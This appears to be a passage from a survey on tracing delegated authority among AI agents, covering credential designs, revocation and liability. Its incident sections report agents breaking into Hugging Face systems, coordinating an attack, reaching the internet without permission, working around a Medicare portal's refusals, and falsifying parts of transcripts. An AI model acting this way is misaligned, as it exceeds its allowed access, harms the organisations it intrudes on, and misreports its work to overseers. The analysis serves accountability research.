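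The protection works only against a holder who has never had an earlier code. The supplier-search agent still knows 1175, and if it leaks that number, the payment agent can spend $300. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular key or network address.

A macaroon limits each branch of a delegation separately, not their combined total. If the purchasing agent gives ten search agents tokens for $300 each, each token is narrower than the original, yet together they permit $3,000. The bank itself has to add up the payments under grant 88 and stop at $500.

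The token doesn't prove who added a restriction either. The employee, the purchasing agent and the supplier-search agent each held a code from which they could have computed 301. If the $250 limit later causes a dispute, the bank can't tell which of them set it.

A valid code also doesn't show that a restriction was sensible. The supplier-search agent could copy an account number from a fraudulent invoice and add the restriction "pay only this account". The bank would enforce it because it is a valid narrowing. Attenuation limits how much a confused deputy can spend, but doesn't ensure that it spends the money sensibly.

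Birgisson and colleagues consider third-party caveats their main innovation. Such a caveat makes a credential valid only if the holder presents fresh proof from another service. The employee could require the accounts department to confirm that the payee is in the supplier register. This would catch the fraudulent account if she thought to require it and the department checked properly.

### Grants that each agent signs

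Verifying a macaroon requires the bank's secret key, so the supplier-search agent can't tell whether the token it receives is genuine and may do an hour's work for a worthless one. Digital signatures solve this problem by letting anyone with the public keys check the whole chain. Each agent signs a grant that contains the next agent's public key, the limits and a hash of the previous grant.

| | Nested actor entries | Macaroon | Chain of signed grants |
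|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone who trusts the issuing server | The service that created it | Anyone with the right public keys |
| What keeps scopes from growing | The issuing server's policy | All restrictions apply together | The verifier compares each grant with the one before |
| Evidence about earlier agents | The server's list of names | None | Each agent's own signature |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a credential that could serve as a link in such a chain. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, the permissions and their context, information about the user, and signatures. Vargas and colleagues credit this design with scope, attenuation and a verifiable chain. They credit Agentic JWT, a 2025 proposal by Abhishek Goswami, with scope and attenuation at each hop. They rate both designs at the lowest of five maturity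 levels and credit neither with revocation.

Each hop adds a signature to the chain, so the last service, such as a bank, can see who was involved. As with any certificate, that service also has to trust whoever registered each agent's key.

### Whether the third hop is out of reach

Otsuka and colleagues claimed in April 2026 that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove, at the third or fourth hop, which person authorised which agent to perform which action. How far this is true depends on what counts as proof. If the bank receiving a request trusts a single authorization server, a token signed by that server can list every agent at any depth. The signature proves that the server issued the list, which may be enough inside one company. When three companies each run their own server, no single server can confirm the whole chain, and the claim looks much stronger.

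This claim is only about deployment, though. Existing cryptography can link three signed grants, and the macaroon design for long chains with one target service dates from 2014.

Vargas and colleagues reach the opposite diagnosis from similar evidence, calling the gap one of "composition, not invention". Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, agrees that developers should extend existing standards and treat new mechanisms as a last resort. He points to token exchange as the way to issue a narrower token for each hop. He works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but he concedes that nobody has solved how to limit the cumulative authority of a deep chain at scale. The ten search agents with $300 each are a small example of that problem.

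The components needed to trace delegated authority have existed for a long time. Birgisson and colleagues noted in 2014 that flexible delegation systems based on public-key certificates, such as SPKI/SDSI, had seen little use in cloud services. They suggested computational overhead, complexity and the need for coordination as possible reasons. Overhead is now less of an obstacle, because computing a signature takes very little computation compared with running a language model. Coordination is probably harder, because agents cross company boundaries more often than earlier programs did.

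The drafts that have appeared since April mostly try to supply this coordination:

- *How to write down the chain.* McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, defines a common structure for actor entries across several kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, whose four authors work for Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, define six ways to preserve and validate a chain, which differ in how much of it the token discloses.
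- *How to name the agents.* Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, derive each agent's identifier from its public key, so that a verifier can check the match without asking a registry.
- *How to check the limits.* The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a September draft, has the verifier check every link against a closed set of attenuation rules, and is meant to work offline.
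- *How to withdraw and audit.* Sweeney combines existing mechanisms for revocation that cascades down the chain and for records that reveal tampering.

Sweeney's draft and the *Agent Delegation Profile* both avoid defining a new token or credential format, which fits the view that composition is missing. All of these documents are drafts, however, and five overlapping proposals can delay a common standard as well as speed it up. They respond to a problem that Beyer (2026) describes in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*: delegation is often buried in an application's own logic, where no other system can read it.

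Commercial products have also advanced. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that Okta for AI Agents became generally available on 30 April 2026. The product finds a company's agents, assigns them human owners and controls their access through a gateway. This helps a company govern its own agents, but proving to an outside organization, such as a bank, that an agent was granted authority is a separate problem. Forkast also notes that SPIFFE has no extension yet for delegation chains.

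None of this refutes the April claim for chains that cross company boundaries. A counterexample would be a bank rejecting a payment because the second of three signed grants, issued by another company, allowed more than the first.

### When permissions have different names

To reject such a payment, the bank has to compare two grants. This is easy if both use the same fields. Grant g′ is no wider than grant g if

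amount′ ≤ amount, actions′ ⊆ actions, payees′ ⊆ payees and period′ ⊆ period.

A program can check four such conditions almost instantly, but the check is harder when two companies use different terms. Suppose the employee's company defines "office supplies" as toner, paper and chairs, while the search company has a permission called "consumables", which covers toner, paper and coffee. Neither category contains the other, so if the search agent receives "office supplies" and passes on "consumables", it removes chairs and adds coffee. A program that compares only the two labels can't detect this. The safe grant is the overlap, toner and paper, but computing it requires both definitions.

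Numerical limits can also be hard to compare. A limit of €230 is narrower than one of $250 when a euro costs $1.05 (it comes to $241.50), but wider when a euro costs $1.10 ($253). A limit of $250 per order is wider than $500 in total if the agent may place three orders. Somebody also has to decide whether the limit includes delivery and tax.

Macaroons avoid the comparison because the target service applies every restriction together, so the resulting authority can't be wider than any single restriction allows. The target still has to understand each restriction. A bank sees a payee and an amount but not the items bought, so it can't enforce "toner only" without evidence from the supplier. If the bank ignores restrictions it doesn't understand, they have no effect, and if it rejects payments that carry them, many honest payments fail.

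Madden (2024) shows how OAuth fields such as scope, recipient and expiry time can serve as macaroon caveats, with the earliest expiry time taking effect. He also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Common field names would solve the easiest part of the problem, since expiry times mean the same everywhere, but each company would still decide what its scope labels mean. McGuinness's IETF profile also leaves this open. It standardises how tokens represent a delegation, while each deployment decides whether a given actor is authorised.

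The *Agent Delegation Profile* is stricter and allows only a fixed set of rules. Two verifiers that follow those rules should reach the same verdict, but companies that need a new kind of limit will have to wait for a new version of the profile.

### How long a withdrawn grant keeps working

Suppose every token lasts five minutes, and at 14:00 the employee withdraws her permission. In the worst case, each agent gets its token at the last possible moment:

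| Agent | Gets its last token just before | Can use it until |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 14:00 | 14:05 |
| Supplier-search agent | 14:05 | 14:10 |
| Payment agent | 14:10 | 14:15 |

The payment agent can therefore keep paying for 15 minutes. In general, with n hops and tokens that last L minutes, the delay can reach n × L minutes. An agent that pays $250 every ten seconds would make 90 payments in those 15 minutes, worth $22,500, if the bank checked only the limit on each payment. If the bank also checks the total spent under the grant, the loss can't exceed what is left of the $500.

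This calculation assumes the servers check only whether the incoming token is still valid. If they also check the employee's original grant at every exchange, they issue nothing after 14:00, and the last token expires by 14:05. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from gives the same result and is easier to apply across companies, because no server has to contact another. Either way, the delay stays at five minutes however long the chain is.

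The token exchange standard allows a server to issue a refresh token when an agent needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, for example to work overnight. The agent can then keep getting new access tokens until a server checks the employee's grant and refuses.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay but require servers to issue tokens more often. If 10,000 chains each have three tokens that last five minutes, the servers issue 100 tokens a second. If the tokens last ten seconds, they issue 3,000 a second.

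Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which Otsuka and colleagues describe, a server can also notify subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. In a chain, however, the employee's server may have no record of the payment agent. The notice then has to pass from company to company, and one crashed or hijacked agent can stop it. Notices therefore shorten the typical delay, but the worst-case delay still depends on when the tokens expire.

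Birgisson and colleagues' third-party caveats put a tighter limit on how long revocation takes. The employee can require each payment to include fresh proof from a revocation service that she has not withdrawn her authorization. If the bank accepts proofs up to ten seconds old, revocation takes effect within about ten seconds, however long the delegation chain is. But if the revocation service fails, every payment stops.

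No design removes this trade-off, because a service that has lost its connection can't learn of a withdrawal. It must either refuse requests or risk accepting a withdrawn grant until it expires. The same applies to the offline checks in the *Agent Delegation Profile*, and Kalyanasundaram makes a similar point about portable credentials, whose issuer is offline when a service verifies them. This is a hard limit on immediate revocation, but revocation within a stated time is still possible.

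Withdrawing a permission doesn't stop an agent from running either. The supplier-search agent can keep searching, use data it has already downloaded and call services with its own credentials. Kalyanasundaram proposes that retiring an agent also remove the identities and delegations of its sub-agents. This requires a current list of them, which can quickly become long. If a purchasing agent calls five search agents and each of those calls five payment agents, the list has 30 entries.

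### Matching the records of several companies

Suppose the bank pays the wrong supplier and the employee's company wants to know what happened. The company's log shows that the purchasing agent sent task 88 to the search company at 14:03:10. The search company's log has job A-5512 at about that time, and the payment company's log has payment 90017. If the search company handles 200 jobs a minute and the clocks may differ by two seconds in either direction, about 13 of its jobs could correspond to task 88.

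Otsuka and colleagues call this matching problem unsolved because no standard ensures that the three logs are consistent or even use compatible formats. They cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents. Many companies would struggle to reconstruct the part of the chain that runs through their own systems.

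A shared reference number would help with honest mistakes. Vargas and colleagues suggest that every privileged action carry the whole chain of agents, the scope used and a hash of the intended task. But a company that wants to hide its part can delete the entry or claim it never received the number. Otsuka and colleagues therefore propose two-way signatures, in which each agent commits to the party above it and the party below it.

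At the second hop, the purchasing agent could sign its grant, which would include a hash of the employee's grant. The supplier-search agent would sign a hash of what it received and return that as a receipt. The purchasing agent could then show that the search company accepted the task, and the search company could show that it acted on an actual grant. Neither could change the limit afterwards without detection, because the hashes would no longer match.

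One party has to sign first, though, and the other can then refuse to sign. The purchasing agent can protect itself by treating the grant as unused until the receipt arrives, and the bank can refuse chains that lack receipts. Two companies that collude can still invent a delegation or leave one out. The receipts show what each party committed to, but deciding who pays for the wrong order requires a legal rule.

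Companies may not want to show one another their whole supply chain. Each company could instead know its neighbours only by opaque identifiers, and an investigator would follow the chain from one company to the next. A correspondent whom Karp quotes on a W3C mailing list accepts that this works for tracing who authorised what. He adds that an agent's behaviour or capabilities may have changed even if the identifier still leads to the right agent, and suggests recording the agent's state when authority is granted and checking it again when the agent acts. Investigating step by step also takes longer, and the investigation stops at the first company that won't answer.

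### Tests for shared permissions, withdrawal and receipts

Vargas and colleagues find that most tests of agent security end after one hop, from user to agent to tool. None of the benchmarks they examined spans several companies, and none measures how long agents further down the chain keep acting after a permission is withdrawn. Researchers could start by building a test that does both, with three companies, separate authorization servers and chains of one to five hops.

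A shared permission vocabulary should probably begin with a narrow field such as office purchasing. Every permission would need a published definition, and every field would need an order that software can check, with "not comparable" as a permitted answer. Independent teams could then compare several thousand pairs of grants from real companies. If none of 3,000 widened grants were wrongly accepted, the rule of three would put the error rate for grants of that kind below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The comparisons would also have to return "not comparable" rarely enough for the vocabulary to be useful.

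For revocation, the most informative measurement is the time between the employee's withdrawal and the last action that any service accepts. An average would hide occasional long delays, since notices usually arrive quickly. Testers should crash some agents, disconnect others and have one suppress every notice. A system with five-minute tokens would pass if no service accepted an action more than five minutes after the withdrawal, plus a small allowance for clock differences, whether the chain had three hops or five. Researchers should also count the legitimate tasks that failed because a token or proof could not be renewed in time.

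To test receipts against cheating, researchers could give investigators the logs of three companies, one of which had deleted, altered or invented entries, and ask them to reconstruct what happened. A good format would let the investigators trace nearly every honest chain and find the first hop where a grant or receipt is missing, without learning the search company's other customers or prices. Cases in which two neighbouring companies cheat together will be the hardest, and the format's designers should state in advance which of these it can't detect.

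## Who answers for what a delegated agent did

Suppose the investigators obtain a complete and accurate log. The supplier-search agent copied an account number from a fraudulent invoice, the payment agent sent $250 to that account, and every grant in the chain was valid. The employee's company wants its money back.

The log shows that the payment agent sent the money, but not whose act caused the loss. The payment agent would have paid the right supplier if the supplier-search agent had given it the right account. The log also doesn't show who could have prevented the loss. The payment company could have compared the account with a register of suppliers, and the bank could have held back a first payment to an unfamiliar account. Under the contracts, the employee's company may have to bear the $250 loss, even though its own agent made no mistake.

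Investigators rarely start with a log like that, and even finding out whose agent acted can take weeks.

### Two incidents and the time it took to identify the agents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could reconstruct the timeline and list the affected credentials from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still didn't know which language model the agents used.

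OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, and said its investigation had also found the same account and an OpenAI hostname (the network name of a server). OpenAI publicly named its models as the source on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

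The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review after the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agency Services Australia notified the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September. The prime minister made the incident public on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

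| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's identification of its agents | 4 days | A quick way to ask a server's owner whether its agents were involved |
| Medicare access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | A verified operator name in the portal's log, and someone to read it |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice to the government | 10 to 40 days | A legal deadline for giving notice |
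| Notice to the government to the report to the cybersecurity centre | 5 days | One address for all such notices |

Giving each agent its own credential would have done little at Hugging Face, because an intruder has no reason to present its own. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. Binding those credentials to keys would have made the copied ones useless, but that would keep an intruder out, not identify it.

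The hostname was a better clue. If Hugging Face already had it on 16 July, a public register linking server names to security contacts could have cut the four days to hours. A hostname identifies only the server the traffic passed through, so OpenAI would still have had to search its own records for the agents responsible. Separate credentials would have helped with that search, because many of OpenAI's research workloads had been sharing one credential for an internal service. OpenAI did not remove the shared credential from new workloads until 5 and 6 July.

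The agent first came to the Medicare portal for ordinary statistics, so it might well have presented a credential naming OpenAI if the portal had required one. After the portal refused some requests and the agent worked around the refusal, staff who read the log could then have contacted OpenAI in June. No identity measure would have shortened the delay between August and 10 September, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

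Naming the company is also easier than naming the individual agent. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a shared board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents chose their own names on the board, and two agents with the same task took names that began alike. The investigators found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A transcript is therefore weak evidence unless it was recorded by software the agent could not access.

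### Finding the decisive error

Researchers have begun to automate the search for the act that made a group of agents fail. Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the culprit by a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new run τ′. The action was a decisive error if

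Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts. Suppose the supplier-search agent copies the account number at step 4, and the payment agent pays without checking at step 9. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss, so step 4 is at fault under the rule.

The Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Researchers tested whether language models could identify both. One method gave the model the whole log at once, another went through it step by step, and a third repeatedly asked which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Giving the model the whole log worked better for identifying the agent, while going step by step worked better for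 identifying the step.

Methods published later in 2025 improve on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, by West, Weng and colleagues, has the model infer why an action went wrong, propose the smallest correction and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in 47.5% of cases on automatically generated systems (baseline 16.7%) and 29.3% of cases on hand-built systems (baseline 12.1%). The method doesn't rerun the agents, so its predictions are untested. *AgenTracer*, by Guibin Zhang and colleagues, reruns agents to build its training data, replacing steps in failed runs until a run succeeds and planting known errors in successful runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data beat much larger commercial models by up to 18% on Who&When.

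These figures don't transfer easily to a dispute. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The 53.5% accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases, so a method's chance of being right can be above 50% overall and still fall below it in a particular case. The logs in Who&When are also complete and come from systems in which a single party could read every message. If the search company in the toner case withheld its logs, a method that must always select an agent might select the payment agent simply because its actions are visible.

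### When no single act was enough

The decisive-error test assumes that changing one action can change the outcome, which was probably not true in the Hugging Face incident. Together, the agents achieved results that Wijk and colleagues believe even long-running agents of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. No agent's contribution was enough on its own, and once hundreds had joined, the outcome probably did not depend on most individual contributions.

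A smaller case shows why the test fails. Suppose a bank releases a payment if at least two of three agents approve it, and all three approve a fraudulent one. If any one agent had refused, the other two approvals would still have released the money, so under the decisive-error test no agent caused the loss.

In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Here, any two of the three approvals were sufficient and one approval alone was not, so all three agents were causes under Wright's test.

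Wright's test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed. The Shapley value from game theory is one way to measure this. Each agent's share is the fraction of all possible approval orders in which its approval is the one that releases the money. With three equal agents, each gets one third. If the payment instead requires a coordinator and at least one of two assistants, the coordinator's approval releases the money whenever it isn't first. That happens in four of the six orders, so the coordinator's share is two thirds and each assistant's is one sixth.

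The calculation requires a known rule linking the acts to the outcome, and nobody has one for 700 agents trading messages over several days. A share of causation also differs from a share of fault, since an assistant that received false information from the coordinator may have done nothing wrong.

### Who could have prevented it

Questions about whether an incident could have been prevented concern people and companies more than agents, and the evidence is usually in emails and shift records. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a security test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw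 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Hugging Face could also have limited the damage. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its ability to limit the damage matters if a court divides the loss, though it doesn't make the company responsible for the attack.

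Courts need a standard for how much prevention to expect. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Suppose confirming a new supplier's account by telephone costs the payment company $2, and 1% of new accounts are fraudulent. For a $250 payment, the expected loss from fraud is $2.50, so the company should make the call. For a $100 payment, the expected loss is $1, so skipping the call would be reasonable.

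When several companies are involved, perhaps none of them could have prevented the harm alone. Reid and colleagues observe that failures can emerge between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach. An organisation that governs every agent can change any of them, but when the agents belong to several companies under shared rules, each company can change only its own. Preventing the harm may then depend on whoever writes those rules.

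### Agency law without an agent to sue

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), agency law determines whom the act binds. A contract binds the principal if the principal gave the agent authority to make it. It also binds the principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. Employers are separately liable for many wrongs employees commit in the course of their work.

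Software only partly fits this scheme. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act nevertheless allows programs to form binding contracts even if no person reviewed their actions. The employee's company can therefore owe a supplier for toner that its purchasing agent ordered at night.

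If a human buyer exceeds her authority, the supplier may be able to sue her as well as her employer. An AI agent owns nothing and no court recognises it as a party, so a supplier that deals with one can sue only the people and companies involved.

Credentials can affect who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose a company's agent has a $500 limit but orders $700 of toner from a supplier that has filled such orders before and doesn't know about the limit. The supplier has a decent argument, by analogy with apparent authority, that the company must pay. That argument is much weaker if the agent's credential states the limit and the supplier could easily have checked it.

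The best-known decision on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which involved about C$800. A passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

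Jake Moffatt didn't have to prove which model had answered, who supplied it or why it went wrong, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it covers one company speaking to its own customer. It offers less guidance for the toner payment, where the mistake arose in another company's agent, two hops from the person who gave the order.

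### Product liability and its limits

A person harmed by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly extends this rule to software, including AI systems. The directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts developers of free software outside commercial activity.

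The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers therefore have a reason to keep good logs, because without them they have little evidence to rebut the presumption. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. An outsider's contribution, such as a fraudulent invoice, doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

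However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Someone whose household agent deletes her family photographs may have a claim, but the employee's company can't use the directive to recover the $250 that its agent's subcontractor sent to a fraudster. The company has to rely on contracts or prove carelessness. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed companion directive that would have made carelessness involving AI easier to prove.

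US courts are working out similar questions case by case:

- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that a company's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the software company itself could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated hiring decisions to it. The "agent" in this ruling is the company, so the claim reaches someone who can pay.
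- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her son's suicide. In 2025 a judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question without a final ruling.
- In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in November 2025, Amazon objects to an AI browser that shops through its customers' accounts. In March 2026 the trial judge found that Amazon would probably succeed, because the customers' permission was not Amazon's permission. Perplexity appealed.

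The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity matters most for delegation, because a chain of grants can prove that a customer authorised the agent even when the website's owner never agreed to give the agent access.

Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. That is fair if it means a complete set of rules written for agents, but some law already applies to them. A California statute in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It rules out the excuse that Air Canada tried, but doesn't determine how the developer and the user should share the loss.

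### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some acts of learning machines there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and has enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while it operates may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
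3. The machine can't be responsible for itself.
4. Some of its acts are therefore nobody's responsibility.

The usual reply to the first premise is that it demands too much. The owner of a large dog can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows it might bite someone and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, a company that gives an agent access to its bank account knows the kind of harm that may follow, even if it can't predict which invoice will mislead the agent. The premise is also more plausible for blame than for payment. The law has long made people pay for harm they couldn't have avoided, as in product liability.

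The second premise needs updating, since the weights of most deployed agents stay fixed while they work. Their behaviour is still hard to predict, because it depends on everything they read. But the company has some control, since it decides whether to deploy the agent, what it may spend and who receives the alerts. In the Hugging Face incident, staff at OpenAI had the power to stop the test and knew on 27 June that agents were misbehaving, so it would be hard to argue that nobody had enough knowledge or control.

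Few people dispute the third premise for current systems. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through registered entities, which would create someone to sue, but an entity with money can pay compensation without being to blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains why the debate persists by distinguishing four kinds of responsibility: blame for a wrong, the duty to explain one's conduct to those affected, public officials' duty to answer for their decisions, and the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. Liability rules can determine who pays without establishing any of these. Matthias's conclusion therefore seems right for a narrow class of cases. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its agent still did something terrible, there may be nobody to blame, though the law can still require someone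 to pay.

### What an Accountability Proof Block proves

If responsibility depends on what people knew and decided, then records of human decisions matter as much as records of agents' actions. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes one such record, the Accountability Proof Block. It covers only the decision about whether an agent system may continue after it has halted because its behaviour drifted too far from its starting point.

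The block contains evidence, a decision and a signature. The system supplies the evidence: a hash of its approved starting state, the estimated drift, the time, a unique event number, a hash of the activity log so far and the cause of the halt. A registered person records a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, with a reason and a scope, then uses her private key to sign the evidence and decision together. A verifier checks that the signature is valid, the signer is on the register and still active, the block is recent, and the event number has not been used before.

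In tests, Fernandez altered, forged or replayed 200 signed blocks in nine ways, and the verifier detected all 1,800 attempts. This is what a sound signature scheme should achieve, so the tests mainly show that the program has no obvious bugs. They also show that the verifier needs to check the event number. When Fernandez submitted one block 1,000 times within the permitted five minutes, a verifier that checked only the time accepted every copy, while one that also checked the event number accepted only one.

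A valid block proves that someone with a registered key signed this decision about this evidence, and that nobody has changed either since. Several other things remain open:

- *Who used the key.* Fernandez excludes stolen keys from the design. The paper claims that a signer can't deny her decision, but she can still say that a thief made it, and the signature can't show otherwise. Requiring two or three signers makes theft harder.
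- *Whether she was entitled to decide.* The block records that a named person chose to resume. Whether her job gave her that power is a question for a separate access system.
- *Whether the evidence was true.* The signature protects the evidence from later changes. If the agent had already falsified its log, the hash would preserve the falsified version.
- *Whether anyone thought about it.* In the main experiment, preset rules in the software made the decisions. Under the default rule, all 1,800 signed decisions were to resume.

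The last of these is the most serious. An organisation could install a key that signs "resume" automatically, and every block would still be valid. Fernandez's program even includes a policy that always resumes. A block bearing an employee's name would then record a decision she never made, much like the careless approvals caused by consent fatigue.

The design also produces a record only if the system halts. Fernandez ran six language models for 500 steps under conditions meant to cause drift. Five crossed the threshold, on average after 151 to 264 steps depending on the model, and the sixth never did. The Medicare portal's blocks didn't stop OpenAI's agent, so there would have been no decision to resume and nothing to sign.

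Ramil and colleagues say the delegation layer of their framework creates "non-repudiable liability", but a signature can show who authorised an agent, not what that person owes for its acts. Their proposal to tie collateral to an agent's actions is more useful, because an injured party can be paid from the collateral even if the owner has disappeared, though somebody still has to decide when payment is due.

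### Research on evidence, causes and shared losses

Investigators need an agreed minimum record for incidents, which should name the operator of each agent. Software outside the agent's control should write the record and regularly deposit a hash of it with another organisation. The operator should also preserve the exact model and configuration so that others can rerun them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators' access to go well beyond this record, letting them run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A narrower first report could give the public the basic facts sooner. Investigators also need to be independent. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, although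 they found no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

Researchers could test such a standard by staging incidents among several companies and measuring how long the victim takes to find the right operator and how often it accuses the wrong one. Some tests should include planted clues, since an intruder can route traffic through an innocent company's server. Naming the right operator within a day in 95% of cases, with almost no false accusations, would be a large improvement on what happened in the summer of 2026.

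To study how to identify causes from partial logs, researchers could take complete logs with known errors, delete everything one company recorded, and test whether a method can still identify who was responsible. "Undetermined" should be an acceptable answer. A good method would return it more often as more of the log is deleted, and about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence would be correct.

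Where the agents still exist, replaying them gives better evidence than reading about them. Suppose investigators rerun a failed task many times from just before a suspect action, and it fails in 90% of runs. With the action corrected, it fails in 40%. If the correction never causes a failure that wouldn't have happened anyway, the probability that the original failure depended on the action is

(0.90 − 0.40) / 0.90 ≈ 56%.

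That is just over the usual civil standard. If the correction reduced failures only to 80%, the figure would be 11%. About 14 replays of each version are enough to distinguish failure rates of 90% and 40%, but distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200. Researchers can also change several agents' actions at once in a replay, which is the only way to find joint causes like the three approvals. The number of combinations grows quickly, so they will need methods for choosing which ones to try.

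When a loss involves several principals, the main choice is whether to make each company pay only a share or hold them jointly and severally liable. Shares seem fairer, but they can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a chain of companies faces a 2% chance each year of losing $10,000, for an expected yearly loss of $200, and any one of them could prevent it for $50 a year. If three companies share the loss equally, each expects to pay about $67 a year, so each has a reason to spend the $50. If ten share it, each expects to pay $20, and none of them will. Putting the whole loss on the company that can prevent it most cheaply would restore the incentive, but a court has to be able to tell which company that is.

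Joint and several liability protects the victim if one company is insolvent, and the companies divide the loss among themselves afterwards. It may also discourage small firms from joining a chain, since each could owe the full amount for another's mistake. Lawyers and economists could compare the rules by giving the same staged case files to several panels of arbitrators, some with complete logs and some without. They should report how much the victims recovered, how long it took, and how often two panels named the same company. If panels usually agree under a rule even when one company's log is missing, that rule would be worth writing into contracts before any legislature adopts it.

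## What identification costs in privacy, access and computation

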